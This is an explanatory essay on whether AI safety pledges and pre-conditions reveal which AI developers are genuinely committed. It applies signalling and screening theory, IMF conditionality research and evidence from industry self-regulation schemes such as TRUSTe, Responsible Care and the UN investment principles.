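# Whether safety pledges and other pre-conditions show which AI developers are committed

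## What pre-conditions are and what they are meant to show

Companies that develop AI models depend on outside bodies for money, government contracts and, in some fields, permission to sell. Those bodies sometimes ask for safety measures first, and such a demand is called a pre-condition. It may be for a signed promise or for finished work, such as the results of a completed test. A government or funder that sets a pre-condition usually hopes to get some safety work done, and often also to learn which developers it can trust later, when safety has become expensive.

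At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a document on how it would handle severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set beforehand. According to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024*, the British Prime Minister said that the commitments "ensure" transparency and accountability from the leading companies.

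Earlier promises had already given some reason for doubt. At the previous summit, at Bletchley in 2023, four large developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, the promised access. Computer Weekly asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge, whether voluntary promises were enough. It replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

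Signing a safety pledge does not by itself show that a developer is committed. The ministry knew that sixteen companies were willing to sign in May 2024. It needed to know whether, two years later, one of them would hold back a model that had failed the company's own tests, even with a rival about to launch a stronger product. A signature helps answer that only if companies with no intention of holding back a model would have declined to sign.

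### The terms

*Commitment* is a developer's disposition to keep its safety measures even when it would gain by dropping them. Governments and companies also use the word for the promises themselves, as the title of the Seoul text does, but a company can sign such promises without having the disposition. Outsiders cannot observe the disposition, and even the company's board may not know how the company will act until real revenue is at stake. Observers therefore look for a *signal*, an observable act from which they can infer the disposition.

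A *pledge* is a public promise about future conduct, whether or not anyone grants something in return. A *pre-condition* is something an actor must promise or do before it receives funding, a contract or approval. If a funder refuses to pay until a developer has publicly promised to test its models, the promise is both a pledge and a pre-condition. The Seoul promises were only pledges. A test report that a buyer demands before signing a contract is a pre-condition but not a pledge.

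The term *prior action* comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot meet their foreign payments and ties the loans to economic reforms. The IMF's *Consultation on the 2018 Review of Conditionality* (2018) defines prior actions as measures that a country agrees to take before the Fund's Executive Board approves financing or completes a review. The Fund sets other conditions for later in the programme. Quantitative performance criteria are measurable limits on things the authorities control, such as government borrowing, while structural benchmarks are reforms that often have no numerical target. Because the IMF pays out most loans in instalments, it pays some of the money on a government's promise to meet these later conditions and checks at the next review. With a prior action, it pays only after the work is done. It can also demand prior actions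 partway through a programme, when a government has drifted from the agreed policies and wants to get back on track.

The IMF working paper *The Incidence and Effectiveness of Prior Actions in IMF-supported Programs* examines whether such requirements, which the IMF calls prior actions, can signal a government's willingness to reform, especially when its track record under earlier programmes is weak. Many AI developers similarly have a short or poor track record, and a government would like something they do today to make up for it.

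### Three gates

Pre-conditions stand at three kinds of gate, according to what the gatekeeper holds back.

A funder can use a pre-condition to withhold money until the recipient has met it. For example, the IMF's Board does not approve a loan until the government has carried out the required steps, called prior actions. An AI funder could similarly pay a laboratory only after it has published its safety tests.

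Customers can set pre-conditions for bidding on a contract. For example, a health ministry that wants software to summarise patient records might consider bids only from developers that have handed over the results of an outside security test. A developer without those results cannot win the contract, even if its product is excellent.

A release gate requires approval before a finished product can reach the public. For example, a manufacturer may not sell a new medicine until the regulator has approved it. The United States has a similar review for AI models, but it is voluntary, and a developer that skips it can still release its model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the review framework, which leading developers accepted at the White House in August 2026 and which the government has not published. A developer can give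 the government a nearly launch-ready model for up to 30 days before release, and officials examine it in a high-security environment.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp, however, because whether a scheme is a gate depends on what happens to developers who stay outside it, whatever its official description. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some of their makers told Nolan that customers may shift towards closed models that count as "government-approved". If many did, the review would become a gate in practice, because buyers would withhold their business from models left out of it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, already calls the scheme a "de facto licensing regime".

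### Pledges with no gate behind them

The best-known AI safety pledges were voluntary promises, not conditions that developers had to meet to gain something. Seven companies made the first set at the White House in July 2023, and the text in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) grants them nothing for signing. Eight more joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the promises as a "bridge to government action", meant to serve until binding rules arrived. The Seoul promises were also voluntary, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

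The most recent of these pledges, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, has six corporate signers. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed pledges in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign this one, and the Accord does not stop either from releasing a model.

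The Accord also differs from a prior action in its timing. Its signers promised outside audits in September, but they did not agree to hire an external auditor by the end of December until a meeting on the 3rd of that month, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes. A gatekeeper that required prior actions would have wanted the auditor at work before it granted anything.

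Most evidence about how AI developers treat safety promises comes from pledges like Seoul's, where nothing depends on signing. This is only indirect evidence about pre-conditions, because companies that broke those pledges might still keep promises attached to a contract, and companies that kept them might not. A careless developer has little to gain from a false promise when nothing depends on it, but has good reason to make one to win a large contract, so a pre-condition may attract more insincere promises than Seoul did. On the other hand, whoever sets the pre-condition can ask for more than companies would offer unprompted, inspect the work before paying, and refuse the next contract.

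### Three questions that people run together

When someone claims that a safety requirement "works", the claim may be an answer to any of these questions:

- Does the requirement sort developers, so that the committed ones meet it and the others stay away?
- Does it change what developers do afterwards, whatever they were like when they agreed to it?
- Did the developer fulfil it at all?

A pre-condition can make developers act more safely or identify the ones who are already committed, and it can do either without the other. Suppose a government gives contracts only to developers with an internal safety team. Every bidder hires one, including the careless ones, so the government can't use the requirement to tell them apart. If the team at a careless company persuades its managers a year later to delay a dangerous release, the requirement has still changed that company's conduct. A rule so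 demanding that only developers who already test thoroughly bother to apply would identify those developers, but the companies that pass would do exactly what they would have done without it.

A government's job determines whether it should want pre-conditions to identify committed developers or to change developers' conduct. A ministry choosing one of five suppliers needs to know which are committed, while a regulator that must deal with every company in the market gains more from a change in their conduct.

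Evidence seldom bears on just one of the questions. The IMF working paper finds that, with a country's track record held constant, prior actions are associated with greater compliance with other structural conditions. It suggests that lenders might use prior actions as a screening device, a requirement that only the kind of borrower they want would choose to meet. That reading is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if early reforms made later ones easier to carry out. Prior actions would then have changed conduct without revealing willingness.

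Outsiders can easily check whether developers have fulfilled some requirements, but not others. The Seoul signers promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, before the next summit, in France. Anyone could check whether the document existed. They also promised to give their safety processes "sufficient resources", and no outsider can say when a company has broken that promise. The frameworks themselves are also worded so vaguely that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses frameworks from twelve developers.

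A lender can waive even a precisely worded condition. When a borrower misses a quantitative performance criterion, the IMF's Board may still waive it if it judges the lapse minor or temporary, or if the government has taken or will take corrective action. Someone who knows only that the IMF released the money cannot tell whether the borrower met the condition or the Board waived it.

### Will and capacity

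A developer can also fail a requirement that it sincerely wants to meet. For example, a company of twelve people may want outside experts to attack its model before release (known as red-teaming) but be unable to afford them. A buyer that insists on a red-teaming report will turn this company away. That may be the right decision, because the buyer needs a tested product whatever the reason for the missing test. But the buyer would be wrong to conclude that the company does not care about safety. A very large developer can easily pay for the same report, so having one is weak evidence of its commitment to safety.

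The wording of a requirement affects how well it separates willingness from capacity. IMF guidelines distinguish conditions on outcomes, where the borrower must reach a target, from conditions on actions, where it must take or avoid a particular step. A government can pass the tax law it promised and still miss its revenue target because the economy shrank, so the law is better evidence of willingness than the revenue is. In AI, "commission an outside test before release" is a condition on an action, and "keep the model's risks below this threshold" is a condition on an outcome. The outcome is closer to what the public cares about, but a sincere developer can fail to reach it. A sincere developer can also lack the capacity to take a required action, as the twelve-person company shows.

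Lenders make some allowance for weak capacity. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that relays the IMF's rules, limited capacity can justify greater use of indicative targets, which are numerical markers that a borrower can miss without needing a waiver. The Seoul text has a loosely similar clause, in which signers agreed to keep investing in their ability to assess risks, set thresholds and apply safeguards. The clause makes sense only if they did not yet have all of that ability, and the text itself refers to the evolving state of the science. They lacked more than money, since nobody yet knew how to make some of the promised measurements well.

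Sometimes a company doesn't meet a pre-condition because the rule itself is unclear. Nolan reports that companies working with open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit a model to the American review at all. If such a company is missing from a list of reviewed models, its absence is not evidence about its intentions.

### Four views

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what an observer can conclude when a developer meets a requirement. Some think a requirement can reveal which developers are committed, provided that it is easier for them to meet than for the uncommitted. A more sceptical view is that signing is so easy, or the reward so attractive, that every developer signs, and the least careful may be the most eager to do so. Others care little about telling developers apart and value a pledge because it gives courts, customers, employees and journalists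 a public promise to hold the developer to later. A fourth view is that observers should judge a developer by how it acted under earlier promises and give a new signature little weight.

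## The case that a costly condition separates committed developers

A pre-condition can show which developers are committed if the uncommitted ones lose more by accepting it. Suppose a government buys only from developers that hand over each new model for a month of outside testing before release. A developer that already spends a month on testing loses little by agreeing. A developer that planned to launch next week loses a month of sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. If the contract is worth more than the careful developer's loss and less than the careless one's, only the careful developer will agree, and the government learns something that neither company could have proved by talking.

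Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s for job applicants and insurance customers, and later applied it to indebted governments.

### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can identify productive workers before hiring them. Every applicant can claim to be productive, so the claim doesn't help the employer tell them apart. Spence argued that education could reveal productivity even if it taught nothing useful, as long as productive people found it easier to acquire.

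In Spence's example, an employer hires from two groups of workers, a less productive group worth 1 each and a more productive group worth 2 each. Anyone can acquire education. Counting money, time and effort, each unit of it costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker one half. The employer believes that workers with at least y* units of education are worth 2 and that all others are worth 1, and pays them those amounts.

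The wage depends only on whether an applicant's education reaches y*, so everyone chooses either none or exactly y*. Reaching y* raises the wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker y*, so that worker will not do it if y* is above 1. It costs a more productive worker half of y*, so that worker will do it if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's belief turns out to be true. At a threshold of 1.5, for example, the education costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive one 0.75, for the same wage gain of 1.

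The same model can also produce a requirement that reveals nothing. Suppose the groups are of equal size, and the employer pays 1.5, their average worth, to anyone who reaches y* and 1 to anyone who does not. Education now raises the wage by 0.5, so if y* is below 0.5, both groups reach it. The employer then cannot tell the groups apart, yet any applicant who skipped the requirement would lose more in wages than they saved on education. Spence concluded that "there can be stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

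He also noted that education may stop working as a signal if it is too productive relative to its cost, because then everyone gets a lot of it. Some safety work has this problem. A developer that cares only about profit will still pay for security testing that prevents expensive break-ins, so the testing is poor evidence of commitment. Work that a careless developer has no commercial reason to do would be better evidence.

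The comparison with hiring is weaker in one respect. Spence's employer learns how productive people are some time after hiring them and can correct a mistaken belief before hiring again. A government might wait years before a developer faces an expensive decision about safety, and until then it can't discover that its requirement failed to separate committed developers from the rest.

### Letting developers choose

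Spence's applicants act first, and the employer interprets their actions. In screening, the side that lacks information acts first by designing the choices. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) presents the classic model of screening.

An insurer cannot see which customers are likely to have accidents. Lecture slides from the University of Ferrara model a customer with income W who pays a premium α and receives β after an accident that costs d. The customer has W − α in a year without an accident and W − d − α + β in a year with one. People who expect accidents give more weight to the second amount, so they will pay a higher premium for fuller cover. The insurer can therefore offer two policies, one with full cover at a high premium and one with partial cover at a low premium. If the insurer has set the terms well, accident-prone customers buy the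 first and safer customers buy the second. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background to the Nobel prize that Spence and Stiglitz shared with George Akerlof, calls this "screening through self-selection".

Suppose an AI funder offers developers a choice between 60 with no conditions and 100 with half paid only if they pass an audit two years later. A committed developer expects a 90% chance of passing, so the second offer is worth 50 + 45 = 95 to it, and it takes that offer. An uncommitted developer expects to have dropped its safeguards by then and gives itself a 10% chance. The second offer is worth only 50 + 5 = 55 to it, so it takes the 60. The funder can now tell the two apart, but it has paid the uncommitted developer 60 to do so. An ordinary pre-condition avoids that expense by offering nothing to developers that decline.

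### When a requirement separates

For a pre-condition to separate developers, three quantities must stand in this order:

cost to the committed ≤ prize < cost to the uncommitted

The prize is everything a developer gains by complying. Suppose a contract is worth 100, and the required safety work costs a committed developer 20 and an uncommitted one 60. Both comply, so the buyer can't tell which one is committed, even though the work costs the uncommitted developer three times as much. If the buyer doubles the amount of work, the costs become 40 and 120, and only the committed developer complies. If the value of the contract then rises to 200 and nothing else changes, both comply again.

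Expense alone therefore does not show that a developer is committed. An observer who hears that a developer spent 60 on safety work also needs to know what the developer got for it and whether a careless rival would have spent the same.

A government contract may also be worth more to a developer than the buyer pays for it. Dhonte (1997), in *Conditionality as an Instrument of Borrower Credibility*, argues that a government can use an IMF programme to convince private investors that its reforms will last, and so gain their confidence as well as the loan. A developer might similarly use a government contract to attract other customers. In that case, a buyer that counts only the value of its own contract will underestimate what the developer stands to gain and set too weak a condition.

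### What compliance does to an estimate

No real requirement perfectly separates committed developers from uncommitted ones. Some committed developers lack the capacity to comply, and some uncommitted ones comply, perhaps because they have underestimated what they would give up. An observer can still work out how much compliance should change an estimate of a developer's commitment.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers are committed, and 95% of the committed developers and 80% of the others meet the requirement. Then 285 committed and 560 uncommitted developers meet it. About 34% of those 845 developers are committed, compared with 30% of all 1,000, so an observer learns almost nothing from seeing that a developer complies.

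Now suppose that only 10% of the uncommitted developers, or 70 companies, comply. About 80% of the 355 companies that comply are then committed. Committed developers behave the same way in both cases, so a list of committed companies that have complied is no evidence that a requirement works. The gatekeeper needs to know how many uncommitted companies would comply.

Failure to comply can suggest that a developer is uncommitted, even when compliance says little about commitment. With the easy requirement, 15 committed and 140 uncommitted developers fail to comply, so fewer than 10% of those that fail are committed. This inference depends on the example's assumption that few committed developers are unable to comply.

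Nobody knows the real percentages, and the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul are far too few to estimate them precisely. Observers therefore have to reason from what each kind of developer gives up and gains by complying.

### The same test for borrowers

Marchesi and Thomas (1999), in *IMF Conditionality as a Screening Device*, model a creditor considering debt relief for heavily indebted countries. Some governments would use the relief to invest and repay, and others would not, but the creditor cannot tell them apart. One possible screen is a debt buyback, in which a government spends its own money to buy back some of its debt. A country that cannot afford a buyback can instead undertake an IMF programme in return for debt reduction and possibly an IMF loan.

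The model is theoretical, so it shows only that a programme could separate borrowers if the model's assumptions hold. But it suggests that a gatekeeper could let poor but sincere AI developers show commitment by accepting demanding conditions, rather than by spending money as rich developers can.

IMF staff wrote in *The Modalities of Conditionality* (2002) that prior actions can distinguish committed governments only if an uncommitted one would "rather forego the Fund's financing than implement these prior actions", while a committed one would be willing to carry them out. They added that it was unclear how often real prior actions met this test, and that this was hard to establish even afterwards. Their preliminary statistics gave the idea little support.

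The test is still useful for AI. Before a ministry treats a requirement as evidence of commitment, it should be able to describe a developer that would give up the contract rather than comply. It is hard to imagine a developer doing so to avoid signing a statement of principles, but a company in a close race with a rival might do so to avoid a month's delay before every release.

### Four kinds of cost

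Costly signals differ in when a developer bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal between states, sunk costs and tied hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that these two differences give four combinations, and added instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two kinds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The examples below adapt its suggestions to a single developer.

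| Kind | When the developer pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the start | No | Building a facility for testing models |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the developer pays only if it breaks its word | Promising publicly to test every model, and losing customers' trust if it does not |
| Instalment cost | Later, often over years | No | Paying for continuing checks on how its data centres use AI chips |
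| Reducible cost | At the start | Yes, the developer recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investing in models whose workings people can inspect, which pays off if the developer goes on using them for safety |

Real signals usually combine these kinds of cost. Building a testing facility is a sunk cost, and staffing it every year is an instalment cost.

Sunk and instalment costs separate developers only if the work is cheaper for the committed ones, as education was for the more productive workers in Spence's model. A flat fee of 50 million costs committed and uncommitted developers the same. With tied hands and reducible costs, the difference comes from the developers' own plans. A committed developer expects to pay little in the end because it plans to keep its word, whereas an uncommitted one expects to pay in full.

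A refundable deposit is the simplest reducible cost. Suppose an uncommitted developer would gain 150 by dropping its safeguards in two years' time. A government offers a contract worth 100 but demands a deposit of 120, which the developer forfeits if it drops them. The developer has three options:

- If it declines the contract and drops its safeguards, it gains 150.
- If it signs and drops them anyway, it gains 100 + 150 − 120 = 130.
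- If it signs and keeps them, it gains 100.

The deposit separates committed developers from uncommitted ones. An uncommitted developer does best to decline to sign. A committed developer would have kept its safeguards anyway, so it signs, gains 100 and gets its deposit back.

The result depends on the amounts. With a deposit of only 80, the uncommitted developer would sign, drop its safeguards and gain 170. If dropping them were worth only 60 and the deposit were 120, it would sign and keep them. The government would then get the conduct it wanted but would not learn which developers were committed.

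Quek tested how people react to each kind of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened another with war over territory, and about what the threat had cost or would cost it, on a scale from 0 to 10. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made the threat more credible when the cost was 10 but not when it was 2. Reducible costs made it more credible even at 2. As described to participants, a reducible cost worked like a deposit, since the country got its money back if it followed through.

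These experiments measured what people believe about imaginary countries, so they cannot show whether actors that pay such costs keep their word. Quek also describes his earlier experiments, from 2016, which bear more directly on separation. Participants randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so paying did carry information. But the people on the receiving end were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it. A government could make the same error by ignoring the information a good requirement provides.

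### Very large prizes

Critics of this view can point out that success in AI is worth so much that a careless developer would accept almost any cost to look careful. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme version of this problem, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk and instalment costs do not work because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from looking restrained, so it will bear the same costs and wait until it is strong enough to attack. Reducible costs could work, but only if they outweighed what the state would gain by attacking.

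A developer that wants a contract is in a much less extreme position, and how much it gains by meeting a condition depends on what the condition controls. Patell and Guest mention American defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. In October 2025 CSET put OpenAI's revenue at roughly $13 billion a year. At that rate, a delay that cost OpenAI a fifth of one month's revenue would exceed $200 million. A defence ministry could therefore ask for something that a careless developer would refuse, unless the developer also expected the award to bring in other business. A condition on release is different because a developer that refuses it loses the whole market for the model, and almost any safety work costs less than that.

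Gatekeepers can require more work when the prize is larger. When the prize rose to 200 in the earlier example, both developers complied, at costs of 40 and 120. If the gatekeeper doubles the work again, the costs become 80 and 240, and only the committed developer complies. Spence derived the general rule. If a unit of education costs one group a₁ and the other a smaller amount a₂, and the prize is 1, any education requirement between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂ separates them. Both limits rise in proportion to the prize. As long as the work costs uncommitted developers three times as much as committed ones, some amount of it will separate the two, however large the prize.

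This reply assumes that both developers value approval equally, but they may not, as in the argument about aggressive states. An uncommitted developer may gain more from approval because it plans to save money by dropping its safeguards once approved. If the work costs it three times as much but approval is also worth three times as much to it, any amount of work that keeps it out will also keep out the committed developer. A gatekeeper would have to find a requirement with a wider gap in cost between the two, or reduce what a developer can gain by dropping its safeguards later.

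Some requirements also cannot be adjusted in small steps. In Spence's example, workers can acquire only one unit of education or three. One unit is too little to distinguish productive workers from less productive ones, and three are more than a productive worker would choose to acquire. A government might similarly find that every developer will accept a week of outside testing and none will accept a year, with no credible test in between.

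Even a well-scaled requirement shows a developer's intentions only at the time it complies. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that an actor's intentions stay fixed, but a country's decision-makers and their aims change. A company's intentions can also change when it replaces its chief executive or falls behind a rival. Repeated requirements, or a deposit that the government holds for years, would reduce the problem.

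### Size and will

The cost of a requirement may depend more on a developer's size than on its commitment. Suppose the prize for complying is worth 100. The required tests cost a large, careless company 30, because it already has the staff and computers, but they cost a small, committed company 150, because it has to hire the staff and rent the computers. Only the large company complies, so the requirement favors the careless developer over the committed one.

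Spence's paper suggests a partial reply. It distinguishes signals, which applicants can change, from indices, such as age, which they cannot. An employer who can see an index may set a separate education threshold for each group, and each group then sorts itself independently. A gatekeeper could treat size as an index and compare large developers only with other large ones. For example, it might ask for testing in proportion to the revenue a developer expects from the model, and pay for part of a small company's tests.

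Adjusting for size removes one distortion, but it does not make the requirement cheaper for committed developers than for careless ones. If every company must spend 1% of its revenue on safety research, careful and careless companies with the same revenue pay the same amount. The gatekeeper still has to ask for something that careless developers particularly want to avoid, such as waiting before a launch or giving outsiders access to an unfinished model. It also has to estimate burdens that it cannot see. CSET warns that companies may view the burden of a signal differently from governments, so a ministry may believe a condition is demanding when developers regard it as routine.

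In principle, a deposit can account for a developer's size, because the government can set it as a share of expected revenue, and test the developer's will, because it is lost only if the developer drops its safeguards. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals for states, but they note that such escrow arrangements would be largely unprecedented for states. With AI developers, someone would also have to decide, years later, whether a company had kept its safeguards.

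## The case that pledges attract every developer, or the worst ones

Sceptics about safety pledges can accept Spence's model but deny that it describes real pledges. Signing usually requires little of a developer and brings a contract or at least good publicity, so sceptics expect every developer to sign. Some even count a signature against a developer, because those with the poorest records have the most to gain from looking responsible.

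Because so few AI developers have signed pledges, the statistical tests of these predictions come from larger schemes in other industries, where researchers could measure how members behaved.

### Promises that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, not binding on the sender and impossible for the listener to check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

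If every sender gains by being believed, the message carries no information. If a ministry gave a contract to any developer that claimed to be committed, every developer would make the claim, just as every applicant would claim to be productive if Spence's employer hired anyone who said so. The ministry therefore does best to ignore the claim.

Crawford and Sobel showed that free messages can still carry some information when the two sides want nearly the same thing. To adapt their model to AI, suppose a developer knows how widely it can safely release a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants to permit exactly the safe level, and the developer wants 0.1 more. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would exaggerate it.

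The regulator can trust a rough statement, however. Suppose the developer says "low" if the safe level is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The regulator then permits the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose safe level is 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers with lower safe levels prefer 0.15, and those with higher ones prefer 0.65. They all therefore tell the truth, though the regulator learns much less than they know.

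The regulator learns less from the developer's message as their interests diverge, and learns nothing once the developer wants at least 0.25 more than is safe.

A general pledge to take safety seriously is closer to the ministry's case than to the regulator's. A developer that wants a contract gains from looking as committed as possible, whatever it intends to do. A sceptic could therefore trust a company that warns the government about a flaw they both want to avoid, and still give no weight to its pledge. Few pledges carry no risk, since a company that breaks one may lose customers, but only if somebody notices.

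### Why a careless company may want the badge more

Adverse selection is a scheme's tendency to attract the actors it was meant to keep out, as when accident-prone customers are the most eager to buy insurance.

A safety badge can have the same problem. Suppose customers already trust a careful developer, so a badge would bring it only 10 in extra sales, while a developer with a poor record would gain 30. If the badge costs 5, both will get it. If it costs 15, only the developer with the poor record will. The higher cost keeps out the wrong company because both would pay the same amount, but the badge is worth more to the developer with the poor record.

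Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this pattern among websites. A company called TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal they could display beside their registration forms. To assess sites, it relied mainly on their own accounts of their practices and on user complaints. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any changes in response. It had revoked two certificates in ten years.

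Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a security firm. Its software entered a different email address in each site's form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware. Among about half a million of the most visited sites, 5.4% of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 without it. TRUSTe had certified Direct Revenue, a company whose advertising software was known to install itself without the user's consent.

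Complex sites have more ways to fail such tests and may also be more likely to buy a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads, and the certified ones were still worse. By Edelman's figures, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A seal can raise a rational observer's trust only if it is more common among trustworthy sites.

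The seal seems to have started well. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 failed the tests, while 3.4% of the 1,554 sites that had it in January 2006 did. Edelman applied recent test results to old membership lists, so these historical figures assume that the sites had not changed. Edelman suggests that the reputable companies that founded TRUSTe gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could then exploit until users noticed.

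The study has other limits. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not limit emails or downloads, so a site could follow every rule and still fail. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Those claims are compatible with Edelman's numbers if the applicants were worse to begin with. But a visitor deciding whether to enter an email address needs to know how the site behaves now, and the seal was a bad guide to that. Still, the seal was only a mild warning, since nearly 95% of certified sites passed.

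### The chemical industry's pledge

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public came to distrust chemical companies in general, and in 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Nash, who studied such codes across American industries, found that trade associations imposed them only where the public thought an industry unsafe or untrustworthy.

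Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox (2000) examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

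King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 were members in 1990. They took the toxic releases that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. They then compared each factory's releases with their estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were larger firms, better-known firms and firms in dirtier lines of business.

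The pledge may not have attracted the polluters, even though this looks like adverse selection. Most of them had probably joined the association before the programme existed, for its lobbying and other services. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms. Whatever the cause, an outsider who took membership as evidence of clean production would have been wrong on average. A list of AI signatories could mislead in the same way if a government invited the largest developers to sign, because it would then show which companies were large.

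A pledge that fails to identify careful companies might still lead careless ones to improve, but King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. In their simpler comparisons, members reduced their pollution more slowly. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

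Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole did fall by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If AI pledges did the same, the developers that refused to sign would face more pressure than those that signed.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relies on companies joining as a whole, while each plant pollutes separately. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may push its owner to join, but should not directly change what the owner's plant in Louisiana releases. The researchers can therefore use the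 pressure in New Jersey to estimate how membership affects pollution in Louisiana. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was reducing its pollution by 4% a year.

That figure depends on the details of the analysis. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimate was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The evidence that membership made pollution worse is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that it brought no large reduction, since the range includes a reduction of at most 2%.

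The draft also compared members with non-members. Members appeared about 20% more polluting before the draft corrected for which firms join, but the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% afterwards. The draft suggests that firms that found pollution hard to reduce joined to look green. This supports the sceptics' account of who joins, though the correction depends on assumptions that researchers can't fully test.

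The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants.

The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. Companies may have been glad to learn from one another how to prevent accidents, but less interested in paying to protect their neighbours. An AI pledge might likewise help developers prevent failures that would drive customers away, but do little about harms to outsiders. Progress on those failures would therefore not show that developers were also reducing harm to outsiders.

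### Money for signing

The United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment come closer than either of these schemes to showing how a funder's money affects who signs and what they do next. Investment firms that sign the Principles promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they choose what to buy. Signing is a pledge, not a formal pre-condition, but clients can reward firms that sign by moving money to them.

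Kim and Yoon (2023), in *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG*, compared actively managed American mutual funds before and after they signed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. Signatories gained an inflow from clients of 4.3% a quarter over the six quarters after signing, compared with the period before, according to ThinkAdvisor's *How Committed to ESG Are Asset Managers Really* (2020), which reported on a draft of the study. But the funds' ESG scores did not improve. In a 2021 version of the paper, Kim and Yoon also found no evidence that signatories were buying shares in companies with high scores or selling those with low ones.

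A fund can act responsibly without changing its portfolio, for example by pressing a company to treat its workers better. Kim and Yoon (2020) also looked at how funds voted and dealt with companies, and again found little follow-through on average. Their results fit the milder prediction, that funds of all kinds sign because clients pay for the signature and don't check what happens next. The results don't show that the worst funds were the keenest to sign. Kim and Yoon urged the institutions that hire fund managers to monitor them more effectively.

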